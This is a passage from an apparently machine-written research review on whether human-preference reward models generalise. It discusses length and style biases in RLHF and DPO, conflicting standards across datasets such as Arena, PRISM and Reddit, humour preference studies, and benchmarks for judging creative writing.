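The result closest to this view is that, in both datasets, length and complexity had at least twice as much influence on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The reward models favoured the longer or more complex answer by default and memorized the exceptions. They also readily ranked helpful answers above refusals, but had to memorize cases in which the reader preferred the refusal. A separate analysis that derived its features from the PRISM data found that the most heavily memorized pairs often had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single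 word.

These results are associations, and each average for unseen pairs comes from only five runs. The unseen pairs also came from the same datasets, so the researchers saw the fallback on length with new readers but did not test it in a new domain. The main models had only 1 billion parameters and were trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy had peaked after one. A more limited check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results. That model memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. In *WorldPM*, whose largest model had 72 billion parameters, reliance on style generally fell as models grew.

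### Length in early RLHF and DPO

The idea that RLHF might mostly teach models to write more dates from experiments in 2023. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-made preferences. The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored everything but length:

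reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The targets were 156, 250 and 120 tokens respectively. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the results with the policy before PPO.

| Measure (%) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
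| Win rate of the longest of eight untuned answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2 | 53 | 27 |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the learned reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it barely rose, and nearly all of the improvement came from a shift to longer bands.

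However, the length-only policy did more than lengthen its answers. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens, against 230 for the policy trained with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight untuned answers gave longer answers than the length-only policy, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this, since it discourages repetitive padding and may have pushed the policy towards fuller description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the learned rewards added little than it is that the improvement came only from length.

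Their training records also fit the account of the loss given above. Most pairs kept a margin near zero throughout training. Large positive margins occurred mainly in pairs where the longer answer had won, and large negative margins mainly in pairs where it had lost.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it showed the same problem. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in a set of assistant dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

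Park and colleagues then looked at the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. On the datasets' own answers, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the policy had written, length explained 30–46% of its variation. The length bias was therefore clear only on unfamiliar answers, though the prompts came from the same domain. Some of the correlation may result from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum over tokens, and a policy's own answers consist largely of tokens that training has made more likely, so longer answers tend to have larger totals.

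### How far reward models and people differ

Experiments since 2025 have changed one feature at a time and compared the judgements of models and people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it back, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. They compared these with the judgements of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data, and of three commercial language models.

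Models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For the reward models, disagreement was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% on lists. People liked lists too, at least in answers to the short chat questions used here. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often on different pairs. The commercial judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

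The training data contained only mild versions of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, Skywork's annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward model had apparently learned strong preferences from small regularities in the data, and readers did not share those preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues caution that synthetic rewrites may not represent natural variation, and that readers notice a feature more when it is the only difference.

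Some more recent reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on school mathematics problems. It compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was short, but chose the correct solution far more often when it was long. Several newer models did worse with the long solution, sometimes choosing a concise wrong answer over it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

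All five models still reward confidence. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, every model favoured the one without the hedge. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models, much as in PRISM.

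A good overall score can hide a model's reliance on style. RM-Bench tests the same judgements under three conditions, in which style favours the correct answer (easy), neither answer (normal) or the wrong answer (hard). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 92.1%, 84.7% and 67.9% for one of its 4-billion-parameter models. The 24-point drop from easy to hard shows how much style affects this model's judgements, but a model that judged by style alone would get nearly every hard pair wrong.

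### A rewarded habit that spread

Surface habits can spread through policies as well as reward models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. By GPT-5.4, the company had traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

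The reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality turned out to favour creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, use of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them.

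Outside the Nerdy personality, the proportional rise started from a much lower base. Based on OpenAI's shares, mentions per response were still roughly 80 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

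This is good evidence that a verbal habit can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because OpenAI does not report that the reward came from people's choices between answers, and the habit spread between personalities rather than genres.

### Gains that remain at equal length

The benefits of preference tuning often persist when longer answers no longer earn more reward, which suggests that it teaches more than surface features. Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference, then trained new reward models. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens per answer, down from 203 before PPO, and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons.

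Results were worse on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely above chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, and the new policy lost to the standard one.

Park and colleagues changed the DPO loss rather than the data, adding α(|w| − |l|) inside its sigmoid, where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers and α sets the strength of the correction. When the preferred answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair changes the policy less, while pairs in which the shorter answer won count for more. At matched average lengths, with GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected policies had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

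On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which time its answers had almost doubled in length. Further training did not improve the win rate. The corrected policy improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that removing the easy gain from length let the model learn harder features of quality.

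A sceptic can reply that the corrected policy may have learned to sound more confident or to use more lists, and that GPT-4 has its own biases. The work of Lamparth and colleagues gives this some support, since a length penalty shortened a policy's answers but also made it overconfident. The gains on Stack and in DPO also came from the source domain, so they are compatible with the narrower claim that only surface features transfer.

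Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with news summaries fits that claim less well, because length seemed to explain at most about half of the improvement. Anyone who attributes the rest to other surface features would need to identify them and show that readers of the summaries were responding to them.

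## The view that standards differ between genres and communities

Some preferences may fail to transfer however well a model learns them. A reward model that matched its source readers perfectly and used no shortcuts would still misjudge answers for readers who want something else. A flippant reply that wins votes on a forum may annoy someone who asked an assistant for help, and two people with the same question may want answers of different lengths. On this view, which answer is better depends on the audience and the purpose, so feedback from one audience leaves part of another's standard unknown.

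On this view, domains can share some standards, but if enough other standards differ, larger models and cleaner data can't fully close the gap between domains. Some features that readers reward in one dataset should then count against an answer in another, even when the answers being compared are the same length. A well-trained judge could also do worse than chance in a new domain because it accurately applies the standard it learned in the old one.

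### Finding the features that readers reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such features in seven preference datasets without specifying them in advance. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so their results leave out the questions on which a shared standard is most likely.

For each pair, they converted both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. A feature is positive when answer A has more of some property and negative when B does. They trained the network without data on which answer people preferred.

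The researchers had GPT-5 read five pairs for which a feature had large values and describe the difference. Another model used only that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature if the labels correlated with its values. They then used a logistic regression that held length constant to estimate how strongly each feature was associated with people's choices. Style control for Chatbot Arena works in much the same way, and its results are also only associations.

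Together, the features improved on chance by an average of 67% as much as a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. A few readable properties account for most of what a reward model can predict about Arena votes but leave much of what HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded unexplained.

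Readers in all the datasets tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to a dataset, and some conflicted. The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
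| Fulfils a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 |
| Gives a definitive answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts definitive opinions | PRISM | −8 |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |

These features come from separate autoencoders and don't match exactly, so Movva and colleagues had a language model check the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM participants disliked more than any other of the 12 features. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment annotators did not.

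Datasets differ in their answers as well as their readers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model for answers with diverse values, and those answers differed more in content. A dataset can reveal preferences only about properties that vary between its answers. The Reddit answers were written by people rather than models, and readers may accept a joke from a forum regular that they would dislike from an assistant.

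### Refusals on Arena

The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on Arena was visitors' dislike of refusals. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had typically declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other had complied. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the compliant answer.

A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. It scored well below chance, rather than near it, because it had learned what Arena's visitors wanted and the test used the opposite standard. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the model's safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the benchmark.

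This is good evidence that a well-learned preference can do harm elsewhere. Movva and colleagues call the original votes misaligned, which is a judgement about whose standard should take priority. The visitors were voting on answers to their own requests, and their votes may have accurately recorded what they wanted.

### A changed criterion or a changed application

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, and gets two answers. One is a plain yes. The other is that an occasional dose is usually fine, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some tablets, so it is worth checking with a pharmacist. Most readers would prefer the second, hedged answer. *Humor Mechanics* (Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy, 2024) includes a joke written by GPT-4: "Complex numbers are great at parties; they always bring their own plane." A hedge such as "although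 this may not be true in every case" would spoil it.

A reader who prefers hedging in medical advice but not in comedy could be applying a single criterion to both, that every phrase should serve the text's purpose. A hedge in medical advice helps the reader decide when not to rely on the advice. Nobody relies on a joke, so a hedge there only gets in the way. A regression would give hedging a positive weight in medicine and a negative one in comedy, which could make the two audiences appear to have opposite standards even if their criterion is the same.

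The standard for judging a text changes when people want different things from it. Two readers may both understand a joke and want to be amused, but only one of them enjoys puns. Knowing what jokes are for doesn't determine which reader a model should please.

A single criterion can always be made to fit every case by making it vaguer, as in "be good for this reader", but then it doesn't predict any of them. Transfer depends on whether a model could predict the reversal without new feedback. A model that understands medical advice and jokes could work out how hedging is judged in each, but it would still need feedback to learn who likes puns.

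Community Alignment contains an example of a standard whose application changes with the question. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. Someone who wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event got advice about thrift shops, and a beginner building a website got advice about hosting on renewable energy. The annotators were apparently applying an ordinary standard of relevance, which would transfer well. A reward model that had learned to penalise sustainability would wrongly do so on a question about cutting household emissions. Engineering-style answers to cooking questions could be a similar mistake, applying a sound criterion in the wrong form.

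The same people also value different things in different conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 PRISM participants had rated from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with a rating 2.14 points lower. In conversations about controversial topics, the increase associated with length was 1.68 points larger, and the decrease associated with refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. Participants typically held several kinds of conversation, so the difference is unlikely to come from different people rating each kind.

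### Stated and rewarded preferences

If people could describe their standards accurately, developers could ask a new audience what it wants instead of collecting preference pairs. PRISM's participants stated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, before they rated any answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether these statements predicted the ratings.

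They first measured each quality from the text. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. Participants who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly reward texts more for scoring higher on its measure. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

When the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that had written each answer, the average effect was 0.93 points. For example, people who cared more about creativity gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. An effect of 0.29 points remained after the researchers removed the influence of each model's overall reputation, so participants were not just favouring the best models.

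This fits the distinction between a criterion and its application. People's preference for informative answers may be stable even though no countable feature makes an answer informative every time. Noise could also explain part of the difference, because opinions averaged over many people are less noisy than a word count.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. Communities can also describe their own preferences poorly. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compared the rules of 100 subreddits with the language that earned approval there and found a persistent gap.

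### Jokes for three audiences

Humour is a useful test because a joke has few standards of correctness to fall back on. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer, using three datasets:

- Reddit contains jokes with preferences derived from users' votes.
- ScaleAI contains jokes by people and by GPT-4, which recruited assessors labelled for Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy.
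- Humor Arena contains 2,543 comparisons of machine-written one-liners by visitors to a website.

A language model described how the jokes in each training pair differed, and the researchers condensed its descriptions into 17 features, such as "Clear Punchline", "Economy of Words" and "Dark Humor". A language model then judged which joke in a pair had more of each feature, and a regression learned a weight for each feature. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

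| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on ScaleAI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| ScaleAI | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The Reddit model was the best on its own data but almost useless on other data, while the ScaleAI model did better on Reddit data than on its own. Differences in difficulty between the datasets don't explain this asymmetry. On ScaleAI data, the Reddit model achieved only 14% of the ScaleAI model's improvement over chance (2 points out of 14), while on Reddit data, the ScaleAI model achieved 67% of the Reddit model's improvement (22 out of 33).

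The 72% suggests that Reddit users and the assessors share some standards, since opposite tastes would have made transfer fail in both directions. Tikhonov and Ivanov report that the regressions selected a clear punchline and subverted expectations in every dataset. The Reddit model presumably also relied on something else. Suppose it gives a clear punchline a weight of 1 and some cue peculiar to Reddit a weight of 3, so that it follows the cue whenever the two conflict. If the assessors are indifferent to that cue, many of the model's choices will look random to them, even though it has learned that punchlines matter. A model trained on the assessors' choices doesn't use the cue, so it can do reasonably well with both audiences.

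That cue may reflect a difference in taste or an accident of the data, and the table can't show which. Reddit users may enjoy a kind of joke that the assessors don't. But votes also depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it, and a model can learn the resulting patterns. A difference in taste would support the view that standards differ, while an accident of the data would be closer to the argument about surface features.

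The asymmetry also calls for caution because it disappeared when Tikhonov and Ivanov scored each joke separately instead of comparing two at a time. The ScaleAI model was then 46% accurate on Reddit, and the Reddit model 51% accurate on ScaleAI. Those models were weak even on their own datasets, with accuracies of 45–63%, but the result shows that the choice of method matters a lot. The datasets are also not fully separate, because Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy's assessors rated 156 jokes taken from Reddit. These jokes averaged 2.38 out of 5 for funniness, below every set of GPT-4 jokes in the study, although all 156 came from the half that Reddit users had voted funnier.

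### Differences within one audience

People disagree even when the genre, the website and the prompts stay the same. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026) studied 276 regular voters on a site for Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players write funny replies to a prompt. It sorted the voters into seven groups by voting history and estimated what each group liked. On a Bradley–Terry scale, self-deprecating humour scored +0.61 in one group and −0.61 in another, and scores for internet slang ranged from +0.65 to −0.60. Most groups liked wordplay and medium-length replies.

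Some of this contrast comes from the method, since the researchers used the same votes to form the groups and to describe them. The groups also overlapped heavily. Still, averaging across all seven groups would combine a strong like and a strong dislike into a score near zero.

Preferences about ordinary answers also vary. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much PRISM's participants valued length, but these were hard to use because participants had a median of only six conversations each. The most helpful kind of personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's preferences improved them by 1.11. For questions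 like PRISM's, developers would currently gain more by learning the shared standard well than by tailoring predictions to individuals.

### Can one model learn several standards?

People who expect preferences to generalise can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a reward model scores each answer in light of its prompt. It can therefore learn to reward hedging after a medical question and penalise it after a request for a joke. Conflicting feature weights in two datasets are a problem for a model that applies the same weights everywhere, but not necessarily for one whose weights depend on the prompt.

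So far, there is only modest evidence that simple ways of using the prompt help. When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to a predictor based on embeddings of the answers, average AUC across datasets rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. They suggest that the request can often be inferred from the answers, so the prompt would add little information. A fine-tuned reward model reached 0.789 on HH-RLHF, and some of its advantage may come from scoring answers in light of the prompt.

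The reply works less well when the prompt doesn't identify the audience. Suppose 80% of Arena's visitors prefer an answer that complies with a certain request, and 80% of HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a refusal. A model trained on equal numbers of both can do no better than chance. If each pair is labeled with its source, the model can be right 80% of the time for both groups. *PrefPalette* uses this kind of information in one model that varies the importance of each attribute across 45 Reddit communities. Its accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. But it learned from Reddit's own feedback, so although the result shows that one model can hold many standards, it doesn't show that the model can infer a new one.

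Describing the audience in the prompt might be enough if the model has already learned what such people like. When Murakami and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to choose the funniest reply as a 45-year-old woman, the correlation between its preferences and those of one group of voters rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The effect was weaker for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody knows whether that group of voters contains many women of that age. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, which tested models on ranking humorous captions, found that personas made little difference. Fine-tuning on the crowd's preferences achieved 82.4% accuracy, compared with a previous best of 67%.

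## Judging creative writing when errors and length are held equal

In many of the tests described so far, a judge can do well by spotting mistakes or favouring long answers. Comparisons of creative writing can remove both clues. If two poems respond to the same request, contain no errors and are about equally long, a judge has to choose between them on their merits as poems or on some surface feature that nobody controlled. This makes creative writing a hard test of whether standards learned elsewhere carry over.

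### Pairs chosen for style

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) compiled WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs. They released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The pairs cover eight genres: functional documents such as cover letters, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humour, poetry, scripts and role-playing. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard.

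Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. An automated screen removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original writing fit for publication, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths were not too different.

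The study tested 21 judges of three kinds. Four were scalar reward models, which output only a score. Three were generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The other 14 were general-purpose language models told to pick the better text for its creativity, style and emotional effect. Researchers call these zero-shot judges because they have had no training for the task.

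The scalar models averaged 52.7% pairwise accuracy and the zero-shot judges 53.9%, both close to chance. One generative model reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues concluded that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging style may require written reasoning. The table gives pairwise accuracy for all seven reward models and the zero-shot judge that did best in English.

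| Judge | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Zero-shot | 68.7 | 62.5 |

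### One exceptional model

The 81.8% is one model's score in its better language, while the 52.7% is an average of four models over both languages. The three generative models average 64.6% over both languages, and two of them stay between 50% and 63%, much like the scalar models. The two 7-billion-parameter generative models both write out their reasoning, but their English scores differ by 25 points, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score.

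Reasoning didn't reliably help the zero-shot judges either. OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, scored 48.1% in English, well below Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no special reasoning mode. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between the zero-shot judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy (r = 0.08).

At least one of the scalar models, RM-Mistral-7B, did far better than chance. It scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, where random guessing would nearly always score within three or four points of 50%. It had learned something useful about English creative writing without being built for it, and did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

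Two of the other English results look unreliable. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Unrelated models would rarely match so closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake. Ying and colleagues' claim that a 27-billion-parameter model does no better than an 8-billion one depends partly on Skywork's English scores, although the Chinese scores also show no advantage for the larger model.

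### How much accuracy varies by genre

Ying and colleagues also report that accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures occur in Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores match whole numbers of pairs out of 11. This suggests that the category had only 11 pairs, so 18.2% would be two correct and 81.8% would be nine, although the paper describes a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language.

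A judge that guessed at random on 11 pairs would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 6.5% of the time. The Chinese scripts also seem to have 11 pairs, so the 21 judges have 42 such scores in total. Random guessing would produce about three scores this extreme, and there are four.

The larger genres give better evidence of real differences. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the annotators on 61.7% of English promotional pairs but only 40.8% of English fiction pairs. Judging by the fractions, each of these genres has more than 200 pairs. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 zero-shot judges scored below 50%. That genre has only about 23 pairs, but the judges' agreement with one another suggests they shared a preference that the annotators did not have.

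### Length and errors were not fully equal

The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians, 962 and 792, are closer, so some very long texts account for much of the gap. The Chinese averages are 1,874 and 1,458. A judge that favored long texts may have had an advantage, but its size depends on how often the longer text in a pair was preferred, which can't be determined from averages. The weak scalar models evidently gained little from length. The one very strong generative model might have gained more, and comparing it with a rule that always picks the longer text would help rule this out.

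Some faults may also have survived the screening. The median rejected Chinese text scored 1, which under the annotators' guidelines could mean rigid templates, awkward word choice or even the wrong language. If such faults made some pairs easy to judge, the judges' poor results are more striking.

Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar models' 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench with the 95% that reward models reach on the objective tasks in RewardBench, and attribute the difference to the absence of errors. But the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators. Researchers could test the explanation by adding factual or grammatical errors to the rejected texts in WritingPreferenceBench. If the same models then scored 90% or more, the missing errors would explain most of the drop.

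### Later scores on the same benchmark

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a much lower score for the best model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which got 59.8% on WritingPreferenceBench. The two studies may have used different selections of pairs, but a different balance of languages can't explain the gap, because the original scores were 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, both higher than 59.8%. The paper's new method, Rubric-ARM, writes criteria for each request before judging, and it scored highest of the models compared, at 63.2%.

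Newer general-purpose models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 263 of the pairs in June 2026, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Some judges often picked the text in a particular position, so they chose a different text when the order was reversed. Each such pair counts as one right answer and one wrong. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives accuracy on the pairs where the judge chose the same text both times.

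| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Pairs with contradictory choices (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 61.6 | 16.0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 43.0 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7 | 55 |

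DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek changed its choice on most pairs when their order was swapped, but it was right on 72% of the others, so it seems to recognise good writing when the difference is clear enough to outweigh the effect of position. Kimi's choices were consistent but matched the annotators' only slightly more often than chance. Better prompting or averaging might help DeepSeek, but Kimi would have to learn different preferences.

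With 263 pairs, differences of a few points between judges mean little. That includes the 2.3 points Qwen3-32B gained from its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering.

### Training on readers' votes

Feedback on stories might teach a model to judge them even if general feedback doesn't. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote on it, and treats the story with more votes as the preferred one. It has 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later ones.

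Votes also reflect exposure, so the researchers used only pairs in which the winning story was posted later and had less time to collect votes. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25%. Among these pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time. The researchers then balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter stories won equally often, much as Singhal and colleagues had done. This controls for length more strictly than WritingPreferenceBench does.

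| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 58.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 59.9 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1 |
| Best scalar model trained on LitBench | 78 |
| Best generative model trained on LitBench, verdict only | 78 |
| Generative model trained on LitBench, with written reasoning | 72 |

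The best scalar model was a Llama with 8 billion parameters. Training on stories put it about 20 points above an untrained Llama of that size, and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge at the time. The untrained judges had a fair chance to allow for the audience, because Fein, Russo and colleagues tried several prompts, some of which asked the model to predict Reddit votes, and used the best one for each family of models.

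In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available reward models on LitBench. Their scores ranged from 57% to 69.8%, with UltraRM-13B the highest. Li and colleagues also trained their own judges on 60,000 preference pairs that mixed some LitBench stories with mathematics, code, safety and general assistance. Their best result with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was 69.6%, only 2.5 points above the same model before training. Including a few stories in a broad mix evidently helps much less than training on stories alone, although the training methods also differed.

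Filtering the votes mattered more than having a large number of them. When *LitBench* trained 1-billion-parameter models on larger, less carefully filtered sets, accuracy levelled off at about 65% without the rule on posting times and about 70% without the length filter. Both models did worse than one trained on the filtered pairs, even though the larger set had more than a million pairs. The model trained without the length filter strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. In *WorldPM*, reliance on length weakened as the Stack Exchange data grew, but length and votes were only weakly correlated in that data. In the *LitBench* data, the longer story won about two-thirds of the time, and training on a million pairs did not remove the reliance on length.

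### What the story judges learned

The 2026 version of *LitBench* uses the sparse-autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues to look for interpretable reasons behind the votes. A simple model using the resulting features picked the preferred story in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Its advantage over chance was only about 40% of the trained judges' advantage. The most influential features included plausible literary qualities such as introspection, emotional resonance, shifts of tone and stories about storytelling. In 50 pairs that the researchers read themselves, winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losing stories.

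To see whether the trained judge was useful beyond Reddit, Fein, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model ranked the stories, and 46 crowd workers in Britain and the United States compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. The workers preferred the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The 2025 version gives 57% and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

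Choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier than judging an ordinary pair, so 56.4% is a modest result. The genre and the kind of prompt had not changed, but language models now wrote the stories, and crowd workers rather than Reddit voters judged them. Either change could have lowered the score, much as joke preferences learned from Reddit failed with other audiences. Disagreement among the crowd workers could also have lowered it.

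### Picking the best of four stories

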